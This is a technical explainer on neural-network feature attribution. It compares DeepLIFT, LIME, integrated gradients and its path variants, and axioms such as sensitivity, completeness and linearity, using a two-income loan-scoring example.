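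To test the rules, Shrikumar and colleagues used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase so that one handwritten digit would turn into another. RevealCancel changed the network's prediction more than the other methods that send scores backwards through the network, and using Rescale instead gave worse results. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so they infer that saturation was uncommon on these images. Because the test erases pixels by setting them to zero, it mainly favours methods that predict the effect of this removal.

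### The same function in a different network

A network with different internal steps can compute the same function, and DeepLIFT's scores may then change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes it an axiom that they should not. Under implementation invariance, two networks that return the same output for every input must receive the same attributions. The paper's counterexample is this pair:

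f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The functions f and g agree everywhere and return 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Both pairs sum to 1, so a check for completeness wouldn't reveal the problem.

The two-feature example has the same problem. For incomes of zero or more, one can also compute it as

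1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x1) − x2)

This network first computes how far x1 falls short of the ceiling and then how much of that gap x2 fills. No applicant's score changes, but DeepLIFT now gives (1/2, 1/2) instead of (2/3, 1/3). The chain rule guarantees that multiplying the slopes along each path and adding the products gives the slope of the whole function, regardless of the network's structure. The same calculation with ratios of finite changes isn't guaranteed to be independent of that structure when units combine several inputs.

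Occlusion, Shapley values and gradient × input all satisfy the axiom, because they use only the function's outputs or slopes. An engineer who wants to know how a particular network works might accept scores that depend on its internal steps. Such scores are hard to defend to an applicant, because retraining the same model from a different random start could change her explanation without changing any decision.

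A second weakness appears when a network multiplies two computed values. The Rescale rule applies to units with a single input and has no ratio for a product. Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient for operations with several inputs, and give this function as an example of what goes wrong:

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2)

At (2, 1) both factors are 1, so the output is 1, and at the baseline it is 0. The first ReLU has a multiplier of 1/2 and the second a multiplier of 1. The gradient of the product with respect to each factor is the other factor, which is 1. The scores are therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1 for x1 and 1 × 1 = 1 for x2. They sum to 2, but the output changes by only 1, so DeepLIFT loses completeness and, like occlusion, counts the product twice.

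This matters for LSTMs, a type of network for text and other sequences, because they multiply signals by adjustable gates. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on LSTMs, and they advise against using this version of it on them. The same caution applies to the attention layers of current language models, which also multiply computed values.

### Is LIME local?

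LIME's perturbations are hard to classify as local or global. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier with a simple model that is faithful near one input. For images, as Mucsányi and colleagues describe it, a segmentation program first divides the photograph into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then greys out random superpixels in copies of the photograph and fits a linear function to the model's outputs on these copies. The function has one on/off variable per superpixel, and its weights, only a limited number of which can be nonzero, are the attribution.

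A copy z that is closer to the original x counts for more in the fit, with weight

exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the two images and σ is a width that the user sets. This weighting is what makes LIME "local". But even the nearest copy has a whole superpixel replaced with grey, so the perturbation is global in the sense used here. A small σ doesn't make the changes to a superpixel any smaller. It gives more weight to copies with fewer or less conspicuous replacements.

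The two-feature example has four copies: both features on (output 1), only x1 on (output 1), only x2 on (output 1), and both off (output 0). Suppose LIME draws all four equally often and fits a linear function with a constant and no limit on the coefficients. Switching x1 on raises the output only if x2 is off, so the score of x1 equals the share of the total weight that falls on copies without x2.

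| Width σ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.269 |
| towards infinity | towards 0.5 | towards 0.5 |

With a small σ, the copy with both features removed has almost no influence, and the scores approach occlusion's (0, 0). With a large σ, they approach (1/2, 1/2), which are the Shapley values here, though the two would generally differ with more features. The small-σ result agrees with the objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that LIME's samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond a flat region around the input.

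For images, the superpixels matter as much as σ. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) notes that LIME's default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift, and calls the segmentation crucial to the explanation. The segmentation determines which pixels LIME removes together, as patch size does in occlusion, except that the shapes of the regions depend on the image. Two redundant superpixels can still hide each other's effect. Mucsányi and colleagues also cite work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found that LIME can give notably different explanations for very similar inputs, and that Shapley-based explanations have the same weakness.

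### Inputs the model has never seen

Another problem with all methods that run the model on altered inputs is that these inputs can be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training. If a grey square covers part of a photograph, the output may change because of the square rather than because of what it covers. Zeiler and Fergus's Pomeranian example is still fairly convincing, because an unfamiliar patch could by itself lower the probability of "pomeranian", but it wouldn't easily explain why the classifier switched to another object that was still visible.

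Such reassurance becomes less reliable as a method removes more features. Exact Shapley values for ten features use 1,024 inputs, and 1,022 of these are mixtures of the actual input and the baseline. For a loan model, they might include an applicant with no income, large debts and 20 years in her current job. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* speculates that such mixtures could distort Shapley values. Detecting redundant features, which can replace each other, requires removing several at once, but this also takes the input further from the model's training data.

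## Integrated gradients and other paths between local and global

In the two-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2), neither a small change to the input (2, 1) nor setting one of the two incomes to zero moves the output from its ceiling. Reducing both incomes together eventually brings their sum below 1, where the gradient is no longer zero. Integrated gradients (IG) can pick up these nonzero gradients because it moves all features from the baseline to their actual values at the same relative rate and adds up the gradients along the way.

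### From the chain rule to the scores

The straight path from the baseline x' to the input x consists of the points

γ(α) = x' + α·(x − x')

where α runs from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zero, the point at α = 1/2 is an applicant with half the income, half the debts and half the years in her job. On this path the output depends only on α, and the chain rule gives its rate of change:

df/dα = ∂f/∂x1·(x1 − x'1) + … + ∂f/∂xd·(xd − x'd)

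The slopes are those at the point γ(α). Each slope is the change in output per unit of xi, and xi − x'i is how much the feature changes as α goes from 0 to 1. The factor x − x' in IG therefore comes from the path, as Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes f(x) − f(x'). The right side becomes a sum with one term per feature, and IG uses each term as that feature's score:

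IGi = (xi − x'i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi(γ(α)) dα, with α from 0 to 1

The integral is the average slope of f in xi along the path. The terms sum to the left side, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x'), which proves completeness for any baseline.

The proof still holds if f has kinks, provided the path only crosses them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires f to be differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too weak, because the whole straight-line path can lie along a kink. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does this for min(x1, x2), whose gradient doesn't exist where x1 = x2. Software returns a value there anyway. If it takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, writing the function as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) gives scores of (1, 0), while writing it as (x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1))/2 gives (1/2, 1/2). Such exact ties should be uncommon in measured data.

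For the two-feature example with baseline (0, 0), the path is (2α, α) and the incomes sum to 3α, which reaches the ceiling at α = 1/3. The gradient is (1, 1) before that point and (0, 0) after it, so the average slope is 1/3 for both features. Multiplying by 2 and 1 gives scores of (2/3, 1/3). DeepLIFT gave these scores for one network that computes the function and (1/2, 1/2) for another. IG gives (2/3, 1/3) for both because it uses only the slopes of the function.

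### How many steps

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at m evenly spaced points:

IGi ≈ (xi − x'i) · (1/m) · (sum of ∂f/∂xi at x' + (k/m)·(x − x') for k = 1, …, m)

Each point takes one backward pass. In the two-feature example, the result depends on how many of the points fall below the ceiling:

| Steps m | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
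| 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Because of completeness, the scores should sum to f(x) − f(x'), here 1, so a sum far from this indicates that m is too small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends this check and reports that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%. For a translation network, which it describes as highly nonlinear, it used 100 to 1,000. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 steps for photographs and suggest judging the gap relative to the size of the output. Passing the check doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because a score that is too high for one feature can offset one that is too low for another.

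### Different paths between the same endpoints

Nothing in the proof of completeness requires a straight line. For any smooth path γ from x' to x, the score

∫ ∂f/∂xi(γ(α)) · dγi/dα dα

has the same property, since dγi/dα simply takes the place of xi − x'i. But the path affects how the total is divided among the features.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). A bank might use such a function to score a couple on the smaller of their two incomes. On the straight path (α, 3α), the first income is always the smaller one, so the gradient is (1, 0) and IG gives (1, 0). Shapley values average over two paths that each raise one income at a time. If the first income rises from 0 to 1 while the second is still 0, the output doesn't change. Raising the second income from 0 to 3 then increases the output to 1, so the second income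 gets all the credit. In the other order, the first income gets all the credit. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

Neither answer follows from f, x and x' alone. IG gives the second partner no credit, although the output would fall to 0 without her income. Shapley values give her half, although she could lose a good part of her income without changing the output. The paper calls a preference between the two somewhat subjective. It argues for the straight path on the grounds that no path is simpler and that, of all methods with a single path, only IG always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. These methods began in economics as rules for sharing costs. There, the straight path corresponds to every participant's demand growing in proportion, and the Shapley paths correspond to the participants arriving one by one.

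### Slopes concentrated near the baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues plotted an image classifier's output along the path from the baseline to a photograph. The correct class's score rose quickly at small α and then flattened, and the largest gradients also appeared at small α. With a black baseline, much of the attribution therefore comes from images that are still almost black.

The calculation is correct, because completeness requires the scores to accumulate where the output changes. But this makes the result fragile. If the applicant's incomes were 20 and 10 instead of 2 and 1, the path would reach the ceiling at α = 1/30. The exact scores would still be (2/3, 1/3), but 20 evenly spaced points would all lie on the plateau, so the computed scores would be (0, 0). The completeness check would catch this error, but it can't show that even the exact scores describe how the model treats applicants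 with almost no income.

One remedy is to space the steps by the model's predictions instead of by α. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image with a baseline prediction that gives every class the same probability, then plans a route to it from the model's prediction for x. The square roots of a set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares sum to 1. The shortest route along the sphere between two such points is an arc called a Fisher–Rao geodesic. Squaring the coordinates of equally spaced points on the arc gives the intermediate predictions. With two classes, the halfway point between a 90% and a 50% prediction is 72%.

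The algorithm starts at x and repeatedly changes the image to move the model's prediction towards the next point on the route. Each step balances progress along the route against the size of the shift in the predictions and the size of the change to the image, and the algorithm limits both sizes. It also penalises speckled changes, partly as a precaution against adversarial examples. To score a pixel, it multiplies the slope of the predicted class's logit with respect to that pixel by the pixel's change at each step, then adds up the results along the path.

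FRInGe changes both the reference and the path. It uses a uniform prediction to represent the absence of information, although Martino and Tschiatschek note that a different prediction, such as one that favours a particular alternative class, may suit other questions. The user no longer chooses a baseline image, but the path still ends at an image, which depends partly on the step limits and the smoothing. The prediction for this image may not be uniform. The scores sum to the difference between the logit at x and the logit at this image.

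Starting at x also has the disadvantage that the algorithm can get stuck if the gradient there is zero. The bank's classifier, with the logits min(1, x1 + x2) for "approve" and 0 for "reject", gives a uniform prediction when both incomes are zero, but its gradient at (2, 1) is zero. Without the smoothing terms, which are meant for images, the algorithm therefore stays at x and returns (0, 0). Real networks are seldom perfectly flat, but IG avoids this problem entirely when its baseline is outside the flat region.

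### Noise from the flat part of the path

IG's heatmaps also contain bright pixels in areas that seem unrelated to the predicted class. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) traces part of this noise to the stretch of the path where the model's output is nearly flat. For one photograph and a black baseline, the output hardly changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, but the gradients there were still large.

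This is possible because the output's rate of change is a sum over all features, and large terms with opposite signs can cancel. In the two-feature example, suppose we add 0.5·(x1 − 2·x2) to the function. This term is zero at every point (2α, α), so the output along the path stays the same. But its slopes of 0.5 and −1 change the scores from (0.67, 0.33) to (1.67, −0.67). The scores still sum to 1, so they pass the completeness check.

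The added term is a real dependence of the function on its features, so IG should count it. In an image network, many of these slopes probably come from irregularities next to the path, where a tiny change to the image could raise or lower the score sharply. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so they accumulate rather than averaging out as randomly directed gradients would. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* had already reported such accumulation in saturated regions.

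**Guided IG changes the path.** At each step, it selects the features with the smallest slopes, regardless of sign, from those that haven't yet reached their actual values (the lowest 10% for images). It moves only these closer to their actual values, then computes the gradient again. Features with steep slopes move later, ideally once their slopes have become less steep. The path that would minimise the accumulated noise can't be computed, because this would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG makes the best choice at each step instead. Its scores are complete, but the steps for a single image can't run in parallel because each depends on the previous gradient.

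To test Guided IG, Kapishnikov and colleagues used paths that start at a photograph, pass through two random points and return to the photograph. They argue that every pixel's score should be zero on such a round trip, because each possible path has a reverse that cancels it. On 200 images with 50 round trips each, Guided IG's mean squared error was about 19%, 24% and 28% of IG's for the three networks they tried. Guided IG's scores therefore depend less on the intermediate points, but the test doesn't show that they divide credit correctly among pixels on an ordinary path.

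Guided IG assumes that steep slopes are mostly noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) objects that avoiding them also discards information. In the two-feature example, both slopes are equal, so Guided IG moves both incomes together and gives the same scores as IG, (2/3, 1/3). If the first income has slightly more weight, as in min(1, 1.1·x1 + x2), and the input is (1, 1), IG gives (0.52, 0.48). Guided IG first moves the second income to 1, because it has the smaller slope. That alone reaches the ceiling, so the scores are (0, 1), even though the first income has more weight.

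To limit such effects, Kapishnikov and colleagues divide the straight path into segments and run Guided IG on each one, so the path has to return to the straight line at points they call anchors. A single anchor at (0.5, 0.5) changes the scores in this example to (0.5, 0.5). They suggest using 20 anchors by default. On photographs of retinas, Guided IG matched experts' markings much less well than IG did when it had no anchors, but slightly better when it had 20.

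**Spectral IG orders the path by the structure of the image.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, treat the difference x − x' as a matrix of pixel values, one per colour channel. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, with a size σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … for each pattern. In photographs, the large patterns usually carry the coarse layout and the small ones carry texture and noise. Instead of fading in all patterns at once, Spectral IG begins with the largest. Pattern i starts to appear at

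si = (1 − ω)·(1 − σi/σ1)

and is complete at si + ω. With their setting ω = 0.4, the largest pattern appears between α = 0 and 0.4, one half as large between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest ones between about 0.6 and 1. Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary IG.

Constructing the path needs no gradients, and in Kim and colleagues' measurements, computing the scores took about 16% longer than IG. For any given number of patterns, adding whole patterns in this order provably gives the closest possible approximation to x − x'. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the scores faithful to the model. The order also depends on where the pixels are. If the values 2 and 1 of the two-feature example are next to each other in an otherwise black 2 × 2 image, they belong to a single pattern and the scores are (2/3, 1/3). If they are placed diagonally, they form two patterns, and the larger value reaches the ceiling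 before the smaller one starts to appear, so the scores are (1, 0). For images, one can defend this dependence as a preference for coarse structure, but a table of loan data has no spatial layout. In a small test on text, Spectral IG approached IG's performance only with a large ω. Spectral IG also keeps a fixed baseline, usually black.

**Entropy-regularised IG changes the weights.** The method of Myana and colleagues keeps the black baseline and the straight path, but at each step it divides the change in output among the features. On a flat stretch there is almost nothing to divide, however large the slopes. Feature i gets the share

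wi = e^(gi²/τ) / (e^(g1²/τ) + … + e^(gd²/τ))

where gi is its slope and τ > 0 is a setting called the temperature. A small τ gives most of the change to the features with the steepest slopes, and a large τ divides it almost equally. Myana and colleagues prove that the instability due to changing weights has a bound proportional to 1/τ. At the extreme, however, every feature always receives the same share, which is stable but uninformative. They therefore choose τ by experiment and find that τ = 3 works for several networks.

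The scores sum to f(x) − f(x') as before. In the two-feature example they are (1/2, 1/2), since both slopes are equal and the method no longer multiplies by x − x'. Individual scores can be misleading, though, because every feature's share is positive. If we add a third feature that the function ignores, τ = 3 gives (0.37, 0.37, 0.26), so the irrelevant feature gets about a quarter of the credit. For x1 − x2 at (2, 1), which could represent income minus debts, IG gives (2, −1) but this method gives (1/2, 1/2), as if the debts had helped. A smaller τ would remove almost all of the irrelevant feature's share, but it would not recover the signs, which are lost when the slopes are squared. The method may be useful for locating an object in a photograph, but it can't tell an applicant whether her debts counted for or against her.

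### Blended inputs

IG avoids the mixtures of actual and baseline values that Shapley values require, but it runs the model on blends of the two. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that blended images generally don't belong to the training distribution either. An equal blend of a black image and a photograph is a dark photograph, and a network may have seen something similar in training. An equal blend of two photographs is a double exposure, which it is less likely to have seen. In the loan model, half of an applicant's income is a realistic value, but a value halfway between owning and not owning a home isn't.

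Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, change the reference so that it resembles the input. They run the network on all its training images and sort the logits into a few clusters, nine for one network and seven for another. For a new image x, they find its cluster and use 20 representative images from it as references, each weighted by the number of training images it represents. They then average the scores over straight paths from these references to x.

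Yang and colleagues motivate this with a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). They consider this misleading because the slopes at both inputs are 3 and 1, and they show that a reference on the same linear piece gives attributions in that 3:1 ratio. But this objection holds only if attributions should reflect the slopes at the input. If the question is how the output rose from its value at (0, 0), the attributions have to include the first part of the path, where x2 has the larger slope.

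Following their argument strictly would also bring saturation back. The gradient is constant on a single linear piece, so integrating along the path just gives gradient × (x − x'). In the two-feature example, every reference on the same piece as (2, 1) lies on the plateau, so the scores are (0, 0). The method avoids this in practice only because its clusters are much broader than linear pieces. With nine clusters for 1,000 classes, each contains over 100 classes on average, so the references can differ a lot from x. The method thus relies on neighbours that are similar enough to x to be relevant but, taken together, different enough to represent absent features. Its references are all real photographs, but the points between them and x are still blends of two photographs.

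### A Gaussian baseline and SmoothGrad

References can be even closer to the input. Suppose each baseline is a noisy copy of x, so that x' = x + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every feature. Then xi − x'i = −εi, and the point at α on the path is x + (1 − α)·ε. Averaging IG over these baselines (a case of expected gradients, which averages over any baseline distribution) gives the score

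average of −εi · ∂f/∂xi(x + (1 − α)·ε)

over random ε and α. SmoothGrad averages ∂f/∂xi(x + ε). The two formulas differ in the factor −εi and in where they take the slope, which is either somewhere along the path or always at its noisy end.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) arrive at an intermediate formula in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. They start from the first-order Taylor expansion around a nearby point z:

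f(x) ≈ f(z) + ∂f/∂x1(z)·(x1 − z1) + … + ∂f/∂xd(z)·(xd − zd)

SmoothTaylor averages each feature's term over many points z. With z = x + ε, this is the average of −εi · ∂f/∂xi(x + ε), which has IG's factor and SmoothGrad's location. For the two-feature example with σ = 1, the three methods give:

| Method | Factor | Location of the slope | Score of x1 and of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | x + ε | 0.079 |
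| SmoothTaylor | −εi | x + ε | 0.104 |
| IG with Gaussian baseline | −εi | between x + ε and x | 0.025 |

Only the scores in the last row satisfy completeness. They sum to 0.05, the difference between the output at x and the average output at the noisy baselines. SmoothTaylor's scores sum to about four times that, because a first-order expansion is inaccurate across a kink. Goh and colleagues therefore claim completeness only loosely.

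Both Sturmfels and colleagues and Goh and colleagues drop a minus sign when they substitute the noise, writing x − x' as ε instead of −ε. For f(x) = x², the noise raises the average output by σ², so the correct IG score is −σ², but dropping the sign gives +σ². Sturmfels and colleagues also compare their formula with the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the noisy input. The two formulas are similar but can give different scores. For a linear function with weights wi, that version of SmoothGrad gives wi·xi, while IG with a Gaussian baseline gives zero because the noise doesn't change the average output.

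### What the path adds

Integrating along a path doesn't by itself overcome saturation. With the Gaussian baseline, most of the noisy baselines lie on the same plateau as x, so the scores are close to zero. The baseline (0, 0) gives (2/3, 1/3) because it lies where the output is lower. With the baseline (1, 0), which could represent a colleague with one income of 1, IG returns (0, 0) again. This is correct because the bank gives the colleague the same score. A hybrid method can therefore account for a difference that the gradient at x misses, but someone still has to choose which difference to explain.

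## The sensitivity axiom and the properties built on it

Nobody knows in advance how much of a model's output should be attributed to a pixel or an income, so attribution methods can't be checked against correct answers. One possible test is to delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the output drops, but a surprising result might come from the unnatural input, the model or the attribution method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports no empirical test that separates these causes, so it starts from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, and rules out methods that lack them.

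### Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b)

Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input x and the baseline x' differ in exactly one feature and f(x) ≠ f(x'), that feature gets a non-zero score.

Sensitivity(b), or Dummy, requires that a feature always get a score of zero if changing it never changes the output of f, whatever values the other features have.

A method that gave every feature a 0 would satisfy Sensitivity(b) but not Sensitivity(a), and a method that gave every feature a 1 would do the reverse. In the two-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2) depends on both features, so Sensitivity(b) doesn't require either attribution to be zero, even at (2, 1), where small changes to the features don't affect the output.

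Some methods violate Sensitivity(b). Entropy-regularised IG gave about a quarter of the credit to a feature that the function ignored. DeepLIFT can also violate the axiom. Its Rescale rule gave scores of (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) for two networks that always return the same output. A network that subtracts the second output from the first always returns 0, so it depends on neither feature, but DeepLIFT's scores for it are (−0.5, 0.5). Methods that draw replacement values conditional on the remaining features can violate the axiom too.

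The word "sensitivity" has other meanings in this literature. Mucsányi and colleagues also call a saliency map a "sensitivity map", because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The gradient measures sensitivity in this sense even though it violates Sensitivity(a).

Other authors use "sensitivity" to mean how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that for networks with ReLUs there may be no limit on how fast IG's scores change with the input. For example, take the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0). For a couple with incomes of 1 and 1.01, IG gives (1, 0), but for incomes of 1.01 and 1 it gives (0, 1). IG satisfies Sensitivity(a) despite this jump. The paper also proves a bound for smoother functions. If no slope exceeds M in size and the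 gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a feature's IG score changes by at most M + L·r/2 per unit, where r is the width of that feature's range.

### The one-ReLU counterexample

To show that gradients violate Sensitivity(a), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As the input rises from the baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at the input is 0 and the only feature gets no credit for the change in output. For the same reason, the paper rejects deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, which send a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is active at the input.

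This function equals min(1, x), so it describes an applicant to the bank who has a single income. Occlusion and IG both give that income a score of 1.

Sensitivity(a) does not apply to the applicant with two incomes, because the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0) differ in both features. Occlusion's scores of (0, 0) therefore do not violate it. Occlusion always satisfies the axiom when it uses the same baseline. If x and x' differ in one feature, resetting that feature turns x into x', so its score is f(x) − f(x'). A photograph and a black image usually differ in thousands of pixels, so the axiom alone usually places no condition on the heatmap.

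A method can also satisfy Sensitivity(a) with a very small score. On the smooth curve 1 − e^(−5x) from the discussion of saturation, the slope at 1 is small but not zero, so the gradient passes despite having almost the same fault as on the ReLU network. Sensitivity(a) is therefore a minimum requirement that can rule out a method but cannot show that its scores are about right.

### Why a lone difference should get credit

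*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* begins its case for the axiom with how people assign blame: they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a network, a baseline input can represent the cause's absence. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature must have caused the difference, so it deserves some of the credit.

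The premise about blame fits an applicant who asks where her score came from, but not a saver who asks where to put the next dollar, because her comparison doesn't involve the absence of a cause. The premise also has a well-known difficulty with redundant causes. For example, neither of the applicant's two incomes gets credit if each is removed separately. This is why the same reasoning can't simply be repeated to extend Sensitivity(a) to the two-income case. The difficulty doesn't refute the axiom itself, which covers only differences in a single feature.

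The premise about absence is weaker. Ancona and colleagues point out that users can't remove a feature from current networks without retraining, so some legitimate input value has to serve as a placeholder. If that value is zero, a zero for income on a loan form could mean either that the income is unknown or that the applicant is known to have none. They call zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice.

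However, the conclusion doesn't need this premise. Suppose the baseline for the single-income function is a colleague who earns 0.5. That baseline doesn't represent the absence of income, but the outputs are 0.5 and 1, and the difference in income is still the only possible source of the difference in score. The premise supports reading the score as the effect of having an income at all. The axiom assumes only that an attribution should account for the difference between f(x) and f(x').

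### Is the test fair to gradients?

A gradient doesn't measure that difference. The slope of min(1, x) at x = 2 is 0 whether we compare with no income or with an income of 1.5. If slopes and contributions serve different purposes, as they do for the saver, the counterexample shows only that the gradient doesn't measure something it was never meant to measure.

A short proof strengthens this objection. Suppose a method uses only the outputs of f in a small neighbourhood of x. Near x = 2, min(1, x) equals the constant function 1, so the method must give both functions the same score. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for the constant, but a score of zero for min(1, x) violates Sensitivity(a). The two axioms therefore exclude every purely local method, however well it describes the model near x, so a violation doesn't show that the slopes are wrong.

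People have used gradients to explain where a prediction came from. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that practitioners regularly inspect linear models by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value, and gradient × input extends this practice to deep networks. Gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero, so it can't be excused from the axiom for lacking one. In the paper's counterexample, the input is 2 and the gradient is 0, so the method gives an attribution of 0 even though the output changes by 1 from the zero baseline. The paper also defines attribution relative to a baseline, so the axiom is partly a decision about how to use the word "attribution".

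The objection therefore holds for a gradient presented as a slope, but not for gradient × input or for a saliency map presented as the reason for a prediction.

### Completeness and Sensitivity(a)

Completeness, which IG satisfies by the fundamental theorem of calculus, is a much stronger condition because it fixes the sum of the scores at f(x) − f(x'). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). If x and x' differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive the whole nonzero difference in output.

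Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the argument from completeness to Sensitivity(a) requires the unchanged features to get scores of zero. They do under IG, because the factor xi − x'i is zero for them. They also do under every monotone path method, because each feature moves from x'i to xi without reversing direction, so a feature that starts and ends at the same value never moves. Under other methods, completeness doesn't guarantee Sensitivity(a).

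This can go wrong when the path takes a detour. If the function is min(1, x1 + x2), the baseline is (0, 0) and an applicant has incomes (2, 0), a path could first raise the second income to 1, then raise the first to 2, and finally lower the second back to 0. The output rises to 1 during the first step and stays there, so the scores are (0, 1). They sum to the correct total, but all the credit goes to a second income that the applicant doesn't have.

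The converse is false. Occlusion, for example, satisfies Sensitivity(a), but its scores for the applicant with incomes (2, 1) sum to 0 instead of 1.

### Friedman's theorem and its gap

Narrowing down the methods requires one more axiom, linearity. It says that the scores for a·f + b·g must equal a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g. For example, if a bank averages two models, the explanation of the average must be the average of the two explanations.

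Guided IG violates linearity because its path depends on the model. At (1, 1) without anchors, it gives (0, 1) for min(1, 1.1·x1 + x2) and (0, 0.5) for 0.5·x2. Under linearity, the attributions for the sum of the two functions would be (0, 1.5). But x2 has the steeper slope in the sum, so Guided IG moves x1 first and returns (1, 0.5).

With zero as the baseline, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Completeness | Linearity | Scores at (2, 1) |
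| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | no | yes | no | yes | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | yes | yes | no | yes | (0, 0) |
| Guided IG | yes | yes | yes | no | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | (1/2, 1/2) |
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | (2/3, 1/3) |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claims that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. It cites a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which Eric Friedman published in 2004, and gives no proof of its own. In Friedman's setting, xᵢ is a participant's demand, f(x) is the cost of meeting all demands, and the scores are the participants' shares of that cost.

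Lundstrom and colleagues' version of the theorem assumes that the cost is zero when there is no demand, varies smoothly, and never falls when a demand rises, and that no one's share is negative. Under these assumptions, a sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) if and only if it is a monotone path method or a weighted average of such methods. Shapley values belong to this class because they average over all paths that switch on one feature at a time.

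Neural networks don't meet these assumptions. Their outputs can fall as a feature rises, they often have kinks, and their attributions must sometimes be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the uniqueness claim is false without these assumptions, because path methods with detours also satisfy all four axioms. For x1·x2 with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), a path that raises x2 to 1, raises x1 to 1, and then lowers x2 to 0 gives scores of (1, −1). This function never falls when a feature rises if inputs are non-negative, so no monotone path could produce a negative score. Lundstrom and colleagues find the same gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's characterization of IG.

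Adding Sensitivity(a) to the list wouldn't close the gap, since a method could follow a straight path when only one feature differs from the baseline and take detours when several do. Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from x' to x.

With this addition they recover the theorem for smooth functions. In the proof, they add a linear function with slopes steep enough that the sum never decreases. After a change of coordinates that moves the baseline to zero, Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. By linearity, they can then subtract the linear function's scores, which are the same for every path. They extend the result to networks with ReLUs, provided the paths don't run along kinks. They conjecture that the original four axioms alone characterize averages over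 paths of any kind, including those with detours.

### What singles out the straight line

The repaired theorem still allows both (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2) for the applicant with incomes (2, 1). To select IG, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that it is the only single-path method that always gives symmetric features equal scores when their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output.

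The paper's proof assumes that one of two features has a larger value than the other at some point on the path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1), and constructs a symmetric function for which their scores then differ. This shows that the two features must stay equal along the path only when they have the same starting value and the same ending value. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that in other cases a path can curve without violating symmetry.

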